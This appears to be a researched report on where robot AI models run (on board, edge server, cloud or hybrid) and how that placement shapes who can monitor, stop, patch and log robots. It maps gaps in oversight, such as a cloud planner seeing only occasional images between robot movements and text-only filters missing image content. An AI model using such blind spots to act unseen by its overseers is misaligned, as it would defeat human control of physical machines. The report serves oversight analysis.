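# Where a Robot's AI Runs and How That Shapes Oversight

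## What embodied AI systems are and what overseeing them involves

An embodied AI system is an artificial intelligence system with a physical body. It perceives its surroundings through cameras and other sensors, decides what to do, and moves. Definitions vary. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) includes industrial robots, autonomous mobile machines and humanoids. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, use the term more narrowly, for the overlap between classical robots and agentic AI (software that pursues a goal over many steps with some independence), and they admit that it is partly a marketing label. The narrower definition excludes a factory arm that repeats one programmed path. That exclusion seems right for oversight, because an engineer can work out beforehand where such an arm will go, but can rarely do so for a machine whose movements a trained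 model generates. Mistakes are also more serious when the system has a body. As Perlo and colleagues point out, purely virtual AI can do harm, but a robot can hit or cut someone directly.

This report uses three examples. The first is a humanoid robot in a home, such as 1X's *NEO*, which the company advertises for US delivery from 2026. The second is the robotaxi, a car that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo had 3,000 of them in February, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The third is a fleet of robots that sort and pack in a warehouse. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, DHL and BMW among the companies bringing robot fleets into their warehouses and plants.

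### From camera image to motor command

When someone asks a humanoid to empty the dishwasher, the robot must break the request into steps and turn those steps into motor commands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's own account of a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, counts 61 separate actions in the job. A common design uses two models in sequence. The slower one, the planning layer, takes the request and the latest camera images and outputs the next step, such as "walk to the dishwasher and open it". The faster one, the action layer, turns that step into motor commands. It is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

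The amounts of data involved are modest. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-armed robot running π0, a widely used VLA. Three cameras supply one small picture each, and the model converts each picture into 256 tokens, the units it computes with. The instruction adds 32 more, for a total of 800. A vision-language part of the model processes these tokens, then a smaller part refines random numbers over ten passes into 50 future actions. Each action consists of 14 numbers, one for each independent movement of the arms and grippers, so one run of the model produces 700 numbers. The short sequence of movements produced by one run is called an action chunk.

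The robot doesn't have to execute the whole chunk before the model runs again. According to *π0* (2024), robots that perform 50 actions a second execute 25 between runs, so the model observes the scene every half-second. Engineers call the number of actions between runs the execution horizon. A longer horizon can make movement smoother, but the robot reacts later to changes. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, call the model blind during the executed part of each chunk. A humanoid walking at 1.4 metres a second, the speed iFixit lists for NEO, covers 70 centimetres in half a second. NEO runs 1X's own model, which may observe the scene more often, so this distance only gives a sense of scale.

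A chunk normally contains target positions, but a motor needs a command for torque, or turning force. Control programs called servo loops make the conversion by comparing each joint's position with its target, up to a thousand times a second, and setting the torque. Network delays would be too long at that rate, so servo loops stay on the robot no matter where the larger models run. Zhang and Deng note that a servo cannot distinguish contact that the task requires from an obstacle. It pushes harder as the error grows, until something gives way or a limit trips. For a person standing in the way, that limit may matter more than the quality of the larger models, at least until the next chunk arrives.

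Many machines depart from this scheme. Figure adds a third, faster layer for balance, and its planning model sends the action layer lists of numbers instead of sentences, so an onlooker could not simply read them. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) drops the VLA. Its planner, the general-purpose model GPT Astra, calls ready-made skills such as picking, placing and opening a drawer. Using these skills, a humanoid tidied a kitchen that was new to it after exploring the room. Warehouse robots may need little planning. In the setting Adamopoulos and colleagues describe, the written instruction stays the same throughout a task and only the images change. A robotaxi's driving system also goes from sensor data to motor commands, but the next step is a manoeuvre such as a lane change.

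### Where the models run, and who controls them

Inference means running a trained model to turn inputs, such as camera images, into outputs, such as movements. On-device inference happens on a computer the robot carries. Figure's *Helix*, which preceded Helix 02, ran even its large vision-language model on board.

Edge-server inference happens on a server near the robot, usually one that the robot's operator runs. It suits warehouses because the fastest chips are too heavy, costly and power-hungry to put on every robot. The robots send camera images over Wi-Fi and receive action chunks back. In the largest test by Adamopoulos and colleagues, one server with four graphics processors ran eight models for 64 robots and met its deadlines on 98% of requests. The operator of such a server can watch or halt all 64 robots from one place, but a fault in the server can also affect all of them.

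Cloud inference happens in a distant data centre, usually one where the model's provider or the robot's maker runs the software. Hybrid inference runs some models, or parts of a model, on the robot and the rest on a server. *ABot-N0* (2026), a technical report on robot navigation, puts the planner on a cloud server and keeps the VLA and motor controller on the robot, so the robot can still steer around obstacles without a connection. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), from Google DeepMind, splits a single VLA, with the large part in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot that produces the final actions.

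None of these terms specifies who controls the computer. If a warehouse's robots depend on a server in the next room, the warehouse's own engineers choose the model version, can record every image and every chunk, and can shut the server down. The same warehouse could instead get its plans from Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's planning model. Google offers that model through a programming interface under its own terms of use, according to the model's documentation (Google DeepMind, 2026). The model is off the robot in both cases, but in the second, Google's staff run the servers and can change what is on them, and the warehouse sees only what it sends and what comes back.

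A model's location does not always show who controls it. The weights of π0 are public, so an operator could run the model on rented processors in a data centre and keep control of it. Conversely, a provider may still control a model that runs on the robot. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 works without a network, but Google limits it to early-access partners (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A maker that can send software to a home robot can also replace its model, even if the owner objects.

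### The oversight tasks and who may hold them

Overseeing a robot comes down to six jobs, and they need not fall to the same people.

| Task | What it involves | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Following what the robot perceives, plans and does while it works, often through telemetry: data a machine sends to its maker or operator about its state and surroundings | Operator; maker or model provider, where the data reach them |
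| Stopping | Bringing the robot to a minimal risk condition, the stable state, such as parked off the road, that a machine should reach when it cannot continue. A heartbeat, a regular signal showing that a connection or program is alive, can trigger this by its absence | Operator, maker's remote staff, bystander, police |
| Patching | Correcting faults, often by over-the-air update: new software or model weights that reach the machine by network | Maker, model provider, or an operator with its own server |
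| Logging | Keeping records that can explain an incident | Whoever runs each computer; regulators may demand the records |
| Securing | Keeping intruders out of the robot, its servers and the link between them. Remote attestation, a signed statement from a chip, tells a distant checker which software was loaded | Everyone who runs a part of the system |
| Verifying | Testing a maker's claims, for instance that a robot works without human help | Regulator; operator, as the buyer |

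The model provider trains and supplies the model, the robot maker builds the machine, and the operator puts it to work. One company often fills several of these roles. Waymo develops its driving system and also operates the fleet. 1X builds NEO, develops its AI model and supplies the remote staff, so the household has only a small part of the operator's role. In a warehouse, the provider, maker and operator may be three different firms, and a task can be left undone because none of them takes responsibility for it. Google DeepMind (2026) says in its documentation for the on-device model that it evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots and that the risks of mobile platforms lie outside that scope. An operator who uses the model on a mobile robot is left to assess those risks.

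Bystanders have fewer oversight tasks, but they may have to do the urgent one. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting. The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a nearby garage. Waymo's staff were in contact throughout. Taking over the car therefore depended on the officer, the company's staff and a working connection between them.

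### Cloud inference, remote assistance and teleoperation

A robot may be connected over a network to a computer or a person, and the two are easy to confuse. In cloud inference, a remote computer runs a model. In remote assistance, a person answers queries from the robot or suggests a course, while the robot keeps control of its movements. In teleoperation, a remote person controls the movements directly.

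Waymo describes its practice as remote assistance. Its staff respond when a car asks for information, and the driving system may use or reject their advice. The advice can go as far as proposing a path, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). About 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, too few to drive the whole fleet by hand. This ratio doesn't show how often agents step in. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies how often their staff do so, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

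Advising a car and driving it are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a person still performs some of it. According to Markey's office, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, which gives the objection some support. Tesla's remote staff can do both jobs. The company told Markey that they may take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

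Where the model runs is separate from how much of the work people do. *Gemini Robotics* shows a robot acting autonomously with most of its model in a data centre. The robot sends images to the cloud part of the VLA, and the decoder on the robot turns the result into an action chunk about a quarter of a second after the image. A cloud model and a human operator can also share a robot. Hansen and Xu (2026) compared Google's planning models in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, and one of their test conditions paired the planner with a person who controlled the robot remotely.

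NEO illustrates the opposite case, in which a person steers a robot that has a capable computer on board. iFixit lists an Nvidia Jetson Thor, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that π0 could run 19 times a second on that chip. Even so, 1X offers a "Scheduled Expert Mode" for chores that NEO has not learned, in which an employee will "remotely supervise its actions". Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes a Wall Street Journal demonstration in which a human went beyond supervising and controlled the robot, which still struggled with basic chores. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* adds that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

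## Finding out where a robot's models run

A robot with a capable onboard computer could run its own models, but it doesn't necessarily do so. NEO, for example, carries a Jetson Thor, but a 1X employee may still be steering it. A robot with a modest computer can also do difficult work by running its models in a data centre. Product descriptions often leave this unclear, so an operator or inspector has to work out where each model runs.

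### An inventory of models and connections

The inventory takes six steps.

1. List every model the robot uses, including those for speech, balance and safety checks.
2. For each model, identify the computer that runs it, down to the machine or the data centre.
3. Establish who controls that computer: who can change the model, read its records and switch it off.
4. Record what crosses the network in each direction.
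5. Record how often it crosses, and how long the robot waits for an answer.
6. Put the robot in a cleared space, cut the link and note what it does. A robot with both Wi-Fi and a SIM card has two links to cut.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets its plans from Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, gets its movements from π0 on the warehouse's own server, and runs its motor controller on board. The inventory might look like this.

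| | Planning layer | Action layer | Motor controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | π0 | Servo loops |
| Computer | Google's data centre | Server in the warehouse | The robot |
| Who controls it | Google | The warehouse | The robot's maker, if it can send updates |
| Leaves the robot | Camera images, sound, text | Three small images, joint positions, the instruction: about 47 kilobytes | Nothing |
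| Reaches the robot | Text, and calls to the robot's skills | 50 actions: about 1.4 kilobytes | Nothing |
| How often | At most one image a second | About twice a second | Up to 1,000 times a second, all on board |
| If the link fails | No new steps; the rest depends on the warehouse's code | Commands run out within a second | Keeps running; a test must show whether it holds position or lets go |

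The entries for the planner come from Google's *Robotics with streaming*, the model's developer documentation. The robot keeps one connection open for the whole task. It sends images, text and sound (at 32 kilobytes a second) and receives text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are named requests such as "navigate" that the warehouse's own software must carry out. Google's sample program doesn't handle a dropped connection, so the warehouse has to write code for that. The documentation uses "heartbeat" to mean a prompt, sent every second with the latest image, that asks the model to check on the task, rather than a signal that a system is still running. Because ER 2 returns only text, a robot that talks needs a separate speech model, perhaps from another company, which adds a column to the inventory.

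An engineer can fill in some of the cells from manuals and contracts, and the others by recording the robot's network traffic. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its destination, volume or timing. For example, two bursts a second of about 47 kilobytes each would suggest that the action layer runs on a computer outside the robot.

A software diagram may not show where a robot's model runs. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a control program that sends its requests over a network when the model runs on another machine, and can send them through shared memory when both run on the same one. The program also records the time of each sensor reading and the origin of each action, and an operator with such records could determine the timing without extra instruments.

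Labels are unreliable because "edge" can mean a chip inside the robot or a server down the corridor. *TANGO* (2026), a humanoid navigation system, has what its developers call a cloud-edge design, in which the robot's images reach the server in about 20 milliseconds. That delay is consistent with a server in the same building or in a data centre in the same region. The inventory should therefore name the machine and its owner.

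### How long an answer takes

Speed does much to decide where a model runs. Jiang and colleagues, all of them at Nvidia, built a calculator called VLA-Perf that estimates how long a robot waits between taking its images and receiving its actions. In simplified form, it adds three terms:

total time = computing time + network latency + bytes sent ÷ bandwidth

The network terms apply once to the upload and once to the download. VLA-Perf calculates the computing time from the model's individual operations. For each one, it uses the longer of two times: the operation's arithmetic divided by the chip's speed, or its data divided by the rate at which the chip reads memory.

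A robot that runs π0 over 5G on a B100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, gets each action chunk in 27.8 milliseconds, about half the time that a Jetson Thor on the robot would need. Network latency accounts for 20 milliseconds, 10 each way. The published rates imply that each request is about 47 kilobytes, which takes 4.6 milliseconds to send at 80 megabits a second. The B100 computes for 3.2 milliseconds. Downloading the action chunk adds almost nothing because the chunk is so small. The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements, in milliseconds.

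| Where π0 runs | Computing | Network latency, both ways | Sending the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 | 0 | 0 | 52.6 |
| B100 server over WiFi 7 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| B100 server over 5G | 3.2 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| B100 server over 4G | 3.2 | 50.0 | 19.8 | 73.0 |
| B100 in a distant cloud, over 4G | 3.2 | 250.0 | 20.2 | 273.4 |

The server responds faster than the robot's own chip over WiFi 7 and 5G, but slower over 4G. In the last two rows, the network causes nearly all of the delay, so a faster chip in the data centre would make almost no difference. The Thor is slow mainly because its memory supplies 270 gigabytes a second, compared with 8,000 for the B100.

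These figures are modelled best cases. Jiang and colleagues checked the computing part against a well-optimised version of π0 on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, which reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. If the same ratio held on the Thor, its 53 milliseconds would become 64 to 72. The check did not cover the network terms, which assume a steady, full-bandwidth connection that a moving robot may not have. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, warn that the handover from one Wi-Fi access point to the next can use up the whole time allowance. They consider variation in the delay the most harmful network problem. An operator should therefore ask how long the slowest 1% of responses take along the robot's actual route, as well as the average.

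Adamopoulos and colleagues compared real chips and found a smaller advantage for the server. Their servers answered up to three times as fast as a Thor, even over WiFi 7, whereas VLA-Perf predicts a factor of six for the B100. The two factors aren't strictly comparable, because Adamopoulos and colleagues used other server chips and limited the Thor to 70 watts, but the server is faster in both comparisons.

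What a delay does to the robot depends on whether it waits. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports on an industrial arm that executed 25 actions at 20 a second, then stood still until the next chunk arrived. Its average rate follows from a short formula:

actions per second = actions per chunk ÷ (waiting time + moving time)

The 25 actions take 1.25 seconds. The waiting time ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, depending on the software and hardware that ran the model. As the wait grew, the measured rate fell from 17.7 actions a second to 5.0. With the longest wait, the arm was motionless for about three quarters of the time. These pauses are visible, whereas a robot that keeps moving while it waits looks smoother but acts on older images.

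### How large a model the robot can carry

A small model such as π0 can run on the robot or on a server, but a larger one may need a server. Jiang and colleagues calculated speeds for hypothetical enlarged versions of π0, excluding network delays. They consider ten runs a second acceptable. On a Thor, the original model, with 2.7 billion parameters, runs 19 times a second, a version with 9.1 billion runs 3.9 times, and one with 16.7 billion runs 2.1 times. A version with 81 billion parameters would need about 163 gigabytes for its weights alone, more than the Thor's 128, but a B100 could run it 9.6 times a second.

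Memory of past events has a similar effect. If π0 also processed images from 1,000 earlier moments, it would slow to 1.3 runs a second on the Thor, compared with 11.7 on the B100. A maker that wants a home robot to remember where it saw the keys has a reason to move the model off the robot, or to store that memory in a form that takes less computation to use.

Measurements from October 2026 show only a weak link between size and speed across different models. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 openly available models on a Thor, one of them in two versions. The fastest took 77 milliseconds per run and the slowest 6.3 seconds, and the number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation. GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0 are similar in size, with 3.1 and 3.8 billion parameters, yet VLA-0 took 53 times as long. VLA-0 writes out its actions as text and needs a full pass through the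 model for each of 208 tokens, while GR00T refines a whole chunk of actions in a few passes. Larger models are slower within a single design, such as the one Jiang and colleagues scaled, but the number of passes matters more than size when comparing different designs.

Ten of the 19 configurations kept up with a simulated robot that executes 20 actions a second. This does not show that they react quickly, because a configuration passes if its computing time divided by the number of actions in a chunk is less than 50 milliseconds. A model that computed for two seconds and then delivered 50 actions would pass, at 40 milliseconds an action, but the robot would start moving based on images that were two seconds old.

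Software affects speed as much as the choice of chip does. On the Thor, π0.5, a successor to π0, took 318 milliseconds per run in its plain form and 44 milliseconds after Xu and colleagues compiled it, moved it to specialised software and stored each weight in four bits. So the modelled speeds are achievable, but a model that an operator simply downloads may run much more slowly, and the fastest software exists for only two of the 18 models.

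Optimising a model also changes it slightly. Xu and colleagues found that compilation alone changed π0.5's actions and could flip a gripper command, such as from hold to release. Using four-bit weights moved the outputs a little further from the original. An inventory should therefore record the software and number format along with the model's name, because safety test results for the version on a workstation may not hold for the version on the robot.

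### Power, cost and the supply of chips

A designer can't just put a data-centre chip on the robot. According to Chiam and colleagues, a current Nvidia data-centre chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a humanoid's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours and the whole robot normally draws a few hundred watts. By those figures, the battery could power the chip alone for about an hour and a half, not the minutes they claim. They are still right that the chip is impractical on a humanoid, because it would use several times as much power as the rest of the robot, which would also have to carry the cooling system.

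Even a Thor shortens a robot's running time. It draws 40 to 130 watts, whereas a robot that sends its images elsewhere needs only 20 to 30 watts for cameras, compression and radio. For example, a humanoid that uses 300 watts, including 130 for a Thor at full power, might run for 6.7 hours on a battery charge. Replacing the Thor with a 25-watt board would extend that to 10.3 hours. Adamopoulos and colleagues cite a loss of up to 45% of running time from on-device inference, compared with 35% in this example.

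The other economic argument for a server is that robots can share its chips. A robot's own chip is idle whenever the robot is, while a server chip can move on to another robot's request. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a shared data-centre chip uses less silicon per robot than a Thor in each robot once it serves about seven robots, and less memory once it serves about five. They expect this to matter because robot chips now come from the same advanced production lines as data-centre chips, which earn Nvidia higher margins. A shortage is some way off, since a million robot chips a year would take only about ten thousand silicon wafers.

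Because of these thresholds, different arrangements suit a warehouse and a home. A warehouse with 64 robots can fill its own server and keep control of it, but a household with one robot can't fill a server. The maker could serve the robots of many households from a data centre, but then the images would travel further, and the maker would control the computer as well as the model.

### Splitting a model and sending a plan

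Chiam and colleagues think a mix of on-board and remote computing is inevitable. They expect the largest developers, such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind, to run the heavy models in data centres and keep a small model on the robot for fast control and safety. Smaller firms whose robots do narrow, predictable jobs may keep running their models on board for longer. But Jiang and colleagues call sharing the work between robot and server generally unattractive. They say it is often slower than using the robot's chip alone and always slower than using the server alone.

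The two analyses divide the work at different points. Jiang and colleagues split a single VLA, so that the server runs the vision-language part and the robot runs the part that produces actions. To produce actions, the robot needs the server's intermediate results, called the key-value cache. For π0, the cache is roughly 15 megabytes, about ten thousand times the size of a finished action chunk. Downloading it takes 44 milliseconds over WiFi 7 and 258 over 5G. With WiFi 7, moving the vision-language part to a B100 saves 24 milliseconds of computing but adds 46 of network time, so the total rises from 53 milliseconds to about 75.

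The hybrid that Chiam and colleagues mainly have in mind puts the planner in the data centre and the VLA on the robot, as in *ABot-N0*. Each step the planner sends may be a sentence or a tool call of perhaps a hundred bytes, which takes no noticeable time to transmit even over 4G. Network latency remains, but a planner that receives one image a second can tolerate a quarter of a second's delay, and the VLA keeps working on the previous step in the meantime. The findings of Jiang and colleagues don't count against this arrangement.

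They also don't rule out every split through a single model. In *RoboECC*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) divided OpenVLA, an older model that produces its actions token by token, between a Thor and a server. The Thor alone took 629 milliseconds, the split version 300 and the server alone 151. The split was faster than the Thor alone because it saved about 440 milliseconds of computing and added about 112 of network time. The researchers had searched for the cut with the shortest computing time within a limit on the server's load, and the result put about six sevenths of the model on the server. A cut near the middle needed almost the same network time but left far more computing to the Thor. It took 587 milliseconds, only slightly less than the Thor alone.

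A good cut can also become a bad one when the bandwidth falls. In one of their examples, each run sends 102 kilobytes across the network, which takes 10 milliseconds on a good connection and 100 when the bandwidth drops to a tenth. Their system forecasts the bandwidth and moves the cut to a point where less data crosses. The division between robot and server can therefore change while the robot is working, so an inventory would have to give the range of possible cuts instead of one.

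Google's split VLA also worked. For the 2025 version of *Gemini Robotics*, engineers cut the cloud part's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, and the robot moved smoothly. So a split model can work when the full model is too large for the robot and the network is good. But neither half can produce actions without the other, whereas a robot that loses only its planner can still finish its current step.

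### Old observations

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a problem that arises in any arrangement with a delay. The cloud's answer describes the scene when the image was taken, which may have changed by the time the robot acts. Waiting for a newer answer slows the robot down, but if it acts on the old one, its movements may no longer fit the scene.

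Chiam and colleagues measured how many robots could share one B300, a data-centre chip. They used DreamZero, an Nvidia model with 14 billion parameters that generates a video of the near future and derives the robot's actions from it. DreamZero needs two data-centre chips to run about seven times a second, and would run less than once a second on a Thor. In the test, the B300 served the robots in turn. Each answer contained 1.6 seconds of motion, so each robot needed its next answer within that time. With seven robots, 99% of the answers arrived within 1.16 seconds and no robot ran out of instructions. A server with eight such chips could therefore serve 56 robots.

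The result assumes a network round trip of 10 milliseconds, which means a server on the premises. It also assumes a single refinement pass for DreamZero. The analysts shortened the computation this way without the retraining that DreamZero's fast version requires, so nobody knows how well the robots would do their tasks.

A robot can also react slowly even when the deadline is met. Suppose each robot sends an image as it starts a 1.6-second chunk and plays every chunk to the end. If someone steps into the robot's path just after the camera has taken an image, the next image shows the person 1.6 seconds later, and the movements based on that image begin after another 1.6. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 4.5 metres in those 3.2 seconds. The robot could cut the worst case to about 2.8 seconds by sending its image later in each chunk, but that would leave no margin for a slow answer.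 Something faster on the robot has to detect the person, whatever the server does.

Moving the model on board wouldn't solve this by itself. *CLIFT* (2026) adapts Google's on-device VLA to the Unitree G1 humanoid. Its chunks also last 1.6 seconds, and the robot replans only after executing the whole chunk. A person who appears just after the robot captures an image has no effect on its planned movements for at least that long. An inventory should therefore state how much of each chunk the robot executes before replanning, alongside the network delay.

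A robot can execute many commands a second while acting on old images. Over 4G and a distant cloud, π0 would deliver 3.7 answers a second if the robot waited for each reply before sending the next image. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the robot would receive 50 answers a second if it sent images continuously, but each answer would still arrive 273 milliseconds after its image. The first *Gemini Robotics* likewise issued 50 actions a second with a delay of about 250 milliseconds. An operator would therefore learn more about how soon a robot reacts by asking its maker how old an image can be when the robot acts on it than by asking how many commands it executes a second.

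### Where current systems run

Some makers state where their models run and others don't. The table separates makers' own statements from what others report.

| System | Where it runs | Who controls the computer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix (Figure) | On the robot, both layers | Figure, as maker of the robot and the model | Figure |
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | Off the robot, on one H100 chip | Not stated | Chiam and colleagues |
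| Gemini Robotics 2, the main VLA | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner | Google's servers | Google | Google |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, the smaller VLA | On the robot | The robot's maker or operator; Google chooses who gets the model | Google |
| HomeBody, planner | Probably OpenAI's servers, since it uses GPT Astra | Probably OpenAI | Inference |
| HomeBody, skills | Not stated | Not stated | None |

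Figure made its statement about Helix in 2025, and in September 2026 Chiam and colleagues still described the model as running entirely on board the robot. They name the chip that runs π0.7, a model with 5 billion parameters, but not the chip's owner. The owner could be the developer, the customer or a cloud company, and who could change or stop the model would depend on which it is.

The most important gap is where the main Gemini Robotics 2 model runs. Parada's July 2026 announcement of the family and Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, describe only the On-Device model as running locally. The 2025 version ran mostly in the cloud, and the existence of a separate on-device model suggests that the new one does too, but this is a guess. The model controls a humanoid's whole body, so a partner testing it would want to know whether a lost connection leaves the robot without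 new movement commands halfway through a step.

There is less doubt about where the planner runs, since developers reach it through Google's programming interface. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells developers not to use the planner for safety-critical work. Hansen and Xu connected it to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and had the robot fetch a snack. In that demonstration, Google ran the planner, while Boston Dynamics had built the robot and the interface used to move it.

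"On-device" describes a model, not necessarily the whole robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends pairing the local VLA with one of Google's reasoning models as a safety layer. If a developer chose ER 2 for this, the robot would be a hybrid that sends images to Google, even though the VLA itself needs no network. According to the same model card, the on-device model performs less well on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints, which gives developers another reason to add a larger model that runs elsewhere.

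Huh and colleagues name HomeBody's planner but not the computer that runs its skills. The skills could run on the humanoid or on a laptop in the same kitchen. The researchers have published their code, so an engineer could look for the answer there, which isn't possible with most commercial robots.

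## Monitoring a robot's decisions while it works

An inventory of a robot's models and computers also shows who can monitor it. To follow the robot's decisions, someone needs access to the instruction, the camera images, the plan and the movements the model proposes. To prevent a harmful action, they also need a point between the model's output and the motors where a person or a program can block the action in time. If a warehouse runs every model on its own server, it can have all of this, even though the company that trained the models may have none of it.

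### Who can see and who can block

| Where the models run | Who sees the instruction and images | Who sees the plan | Who sees the movements | Who could block an action beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot, with the maker's software and telemetry | The maker, as far as telemetry includes them | The maker, with the same limit | The maker, with the same limit | Software on the robot, under the maker's rules |
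| On the robot, from downloaded weights | The operator | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| On a server in the warehouse | The operator | The operator | The operator | The operator, on the server or the robot |
| In the cloud, including the VLA | The provider and the operator | The provider; the operator, if the provider returns it | The provider and the operator | The provider, before it sends a chunk; the operator, before the robot executes it |
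| Hybrid, with only the planner in the cloud | The operator; the provider, for whatever the robot sends | The provider and the operator | The operator | The provider can refuse to plan a step; only the operator can block a movement |

"Movements" here means action chunks. The torque commands stay on the robot in every arrangement. The table applies when the operator can read its own robot's software. A household usually can't, so in a home the maker often has the access listed for the operator.

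Every request to a cloud-hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can screen the instruction and images, refuse to answer, or suspend the customer's account. According to Google DeepMind's documentation, Google's robotics models already reject requests from developers who have not restricted their API key, the code that identifies an account. But a suspension cuts off every robot on the account, including any that are carrying something, and the provider must first notice a pattern of misuse. Screening works on single requests, but only if the filter can interpret images. In a warehouse where the written instruction stays the same throughout a task, a text-only filter would miss almost everything.

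Even within one family of models, how much the developer can see depends on where the model runs. If an operator downloads the weights of π0 and runs them on its own machine, the developer receives no data. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that π models also became available in October 2026 through the Pi API, a cloud service that adapts a model to a customer's robot data and then runs it. When a robot uses this service, its camera images go to computers where the provider could inspect them.

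Google supplies Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 only to selected testers, so it can vet them before they get the model. What it learns about their robots afterwards depends on the telemetry they agree to send.

### What a cloud planner misses

In a hybrid, the provider can see the plan but perhaps not the movements that follow. Suppose Google's planner, ER 2, tells a robot to put a cup on a shelf, and a VLA on the robot takes ten seconds to do it. At 50 actions a second, the robot executes 500 actions. Google receives about ten images, because the planner accepts at most one a second, and then a message that the step succeeded or failed. If the robot swings the cup past someone's face between two images, Google may record an ordinary success.

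The planner can also judge the result from the images, but not very reliably. Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could place each video frame in one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, better than the other models they tested. Many of its wrong answers may have been off by only one band. In another test, ER 2 had to find a specific moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to overfill a cup.

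Another of Google's comparisons shows how much depends on the layer below the planner. According to Google DeepMind, ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person who controlled the robot remotely and 60.0% when it directed a VLA on a real robot. The planner was the same, so the 14-point difference comes from whoever or whatever carried out its instructions. If a VLA on the robot carries them out, the planner's provider cannot see why a step went wrong. The operator has the records from both the planner and the VLA and is in the best position to compare them.

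### Safety screening in the Gemini Robotics models

Google launched its first on-device VLA in June 2025 for robots with a poor network connection or none. Parada (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, that Google handled "semantic and content safety using the Live API". Semantic safety concerns what an action means in its setting, such as whether the object a robot is about to put in water is a phone. The Live API is a Google cloud service, so a robot running the model offline would work without that screening.

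A news article from the time, *Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, reported that the on-device model was only a VLA, so developers had to build in safety themselves. It quoted Parada on the full system, in which one model reasons about what is safe, a VLA produces options, and a low-level controller limits force and speed. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommended that developers connect the VLA to a reasoning model for semantic safety and to controllers that prevent collisions and moderate force.

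On-Device 2, from July 2026, divides the work in the same way. In its model card, Google DeepMind again recommends a reasoning model and low-level controllers, and now also recommends safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. The card describes more testing than the previous one but gives no results. For particular robots, Google tracked collision rates, motion quality and performance in unfamiliar conditions, and tried to provoke failures.

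Google also notes that On-Device 2 cannot produce harmful text, because it outputs only movements. The drawback is that a supervisor monitoring the robot gets only numbers. Gemini Robotics 1.5, an earlier and larger Google VLA, could explain its reasoning in ordinary language (Google DeepMind, 2025). A supervisor could read that explanation, though it might not match what actually determined the movement.

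The recommendation to add a reasoning model conflicts with the terms of Google's current one, ER 2. Google DeepMind bans its use in safety-critical settings, including any where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A home robot that handles knives seems to fit that description. The recommendation is compatible with the ban only if ER 2 is an extra check on a robot that would be acceptably safe without it. Google is similarly cautious about stopping for people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes how its models detect a person who enters the work area, but says the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

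Google has since released a newer VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented on 10 November as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google published a test of resistance to malicious instructions on the same day, according to *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither the model nor the test provides the screening that On-Device 2 lacks.

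### How Google tests a planner as a supervisor

ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark Google introduced with ER 2, tests whether a planner can safely direct a VLA. Hansen and Xu list four abilities it covers: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person for clarification. Parada's example is refusing an unsafe tool call. The design suits a hybrid, because a cloud planner has most influence just before it issues a call. Neither launch post gives a score for ASIMOV-Agentic, but both refer readers to a separate safety report.

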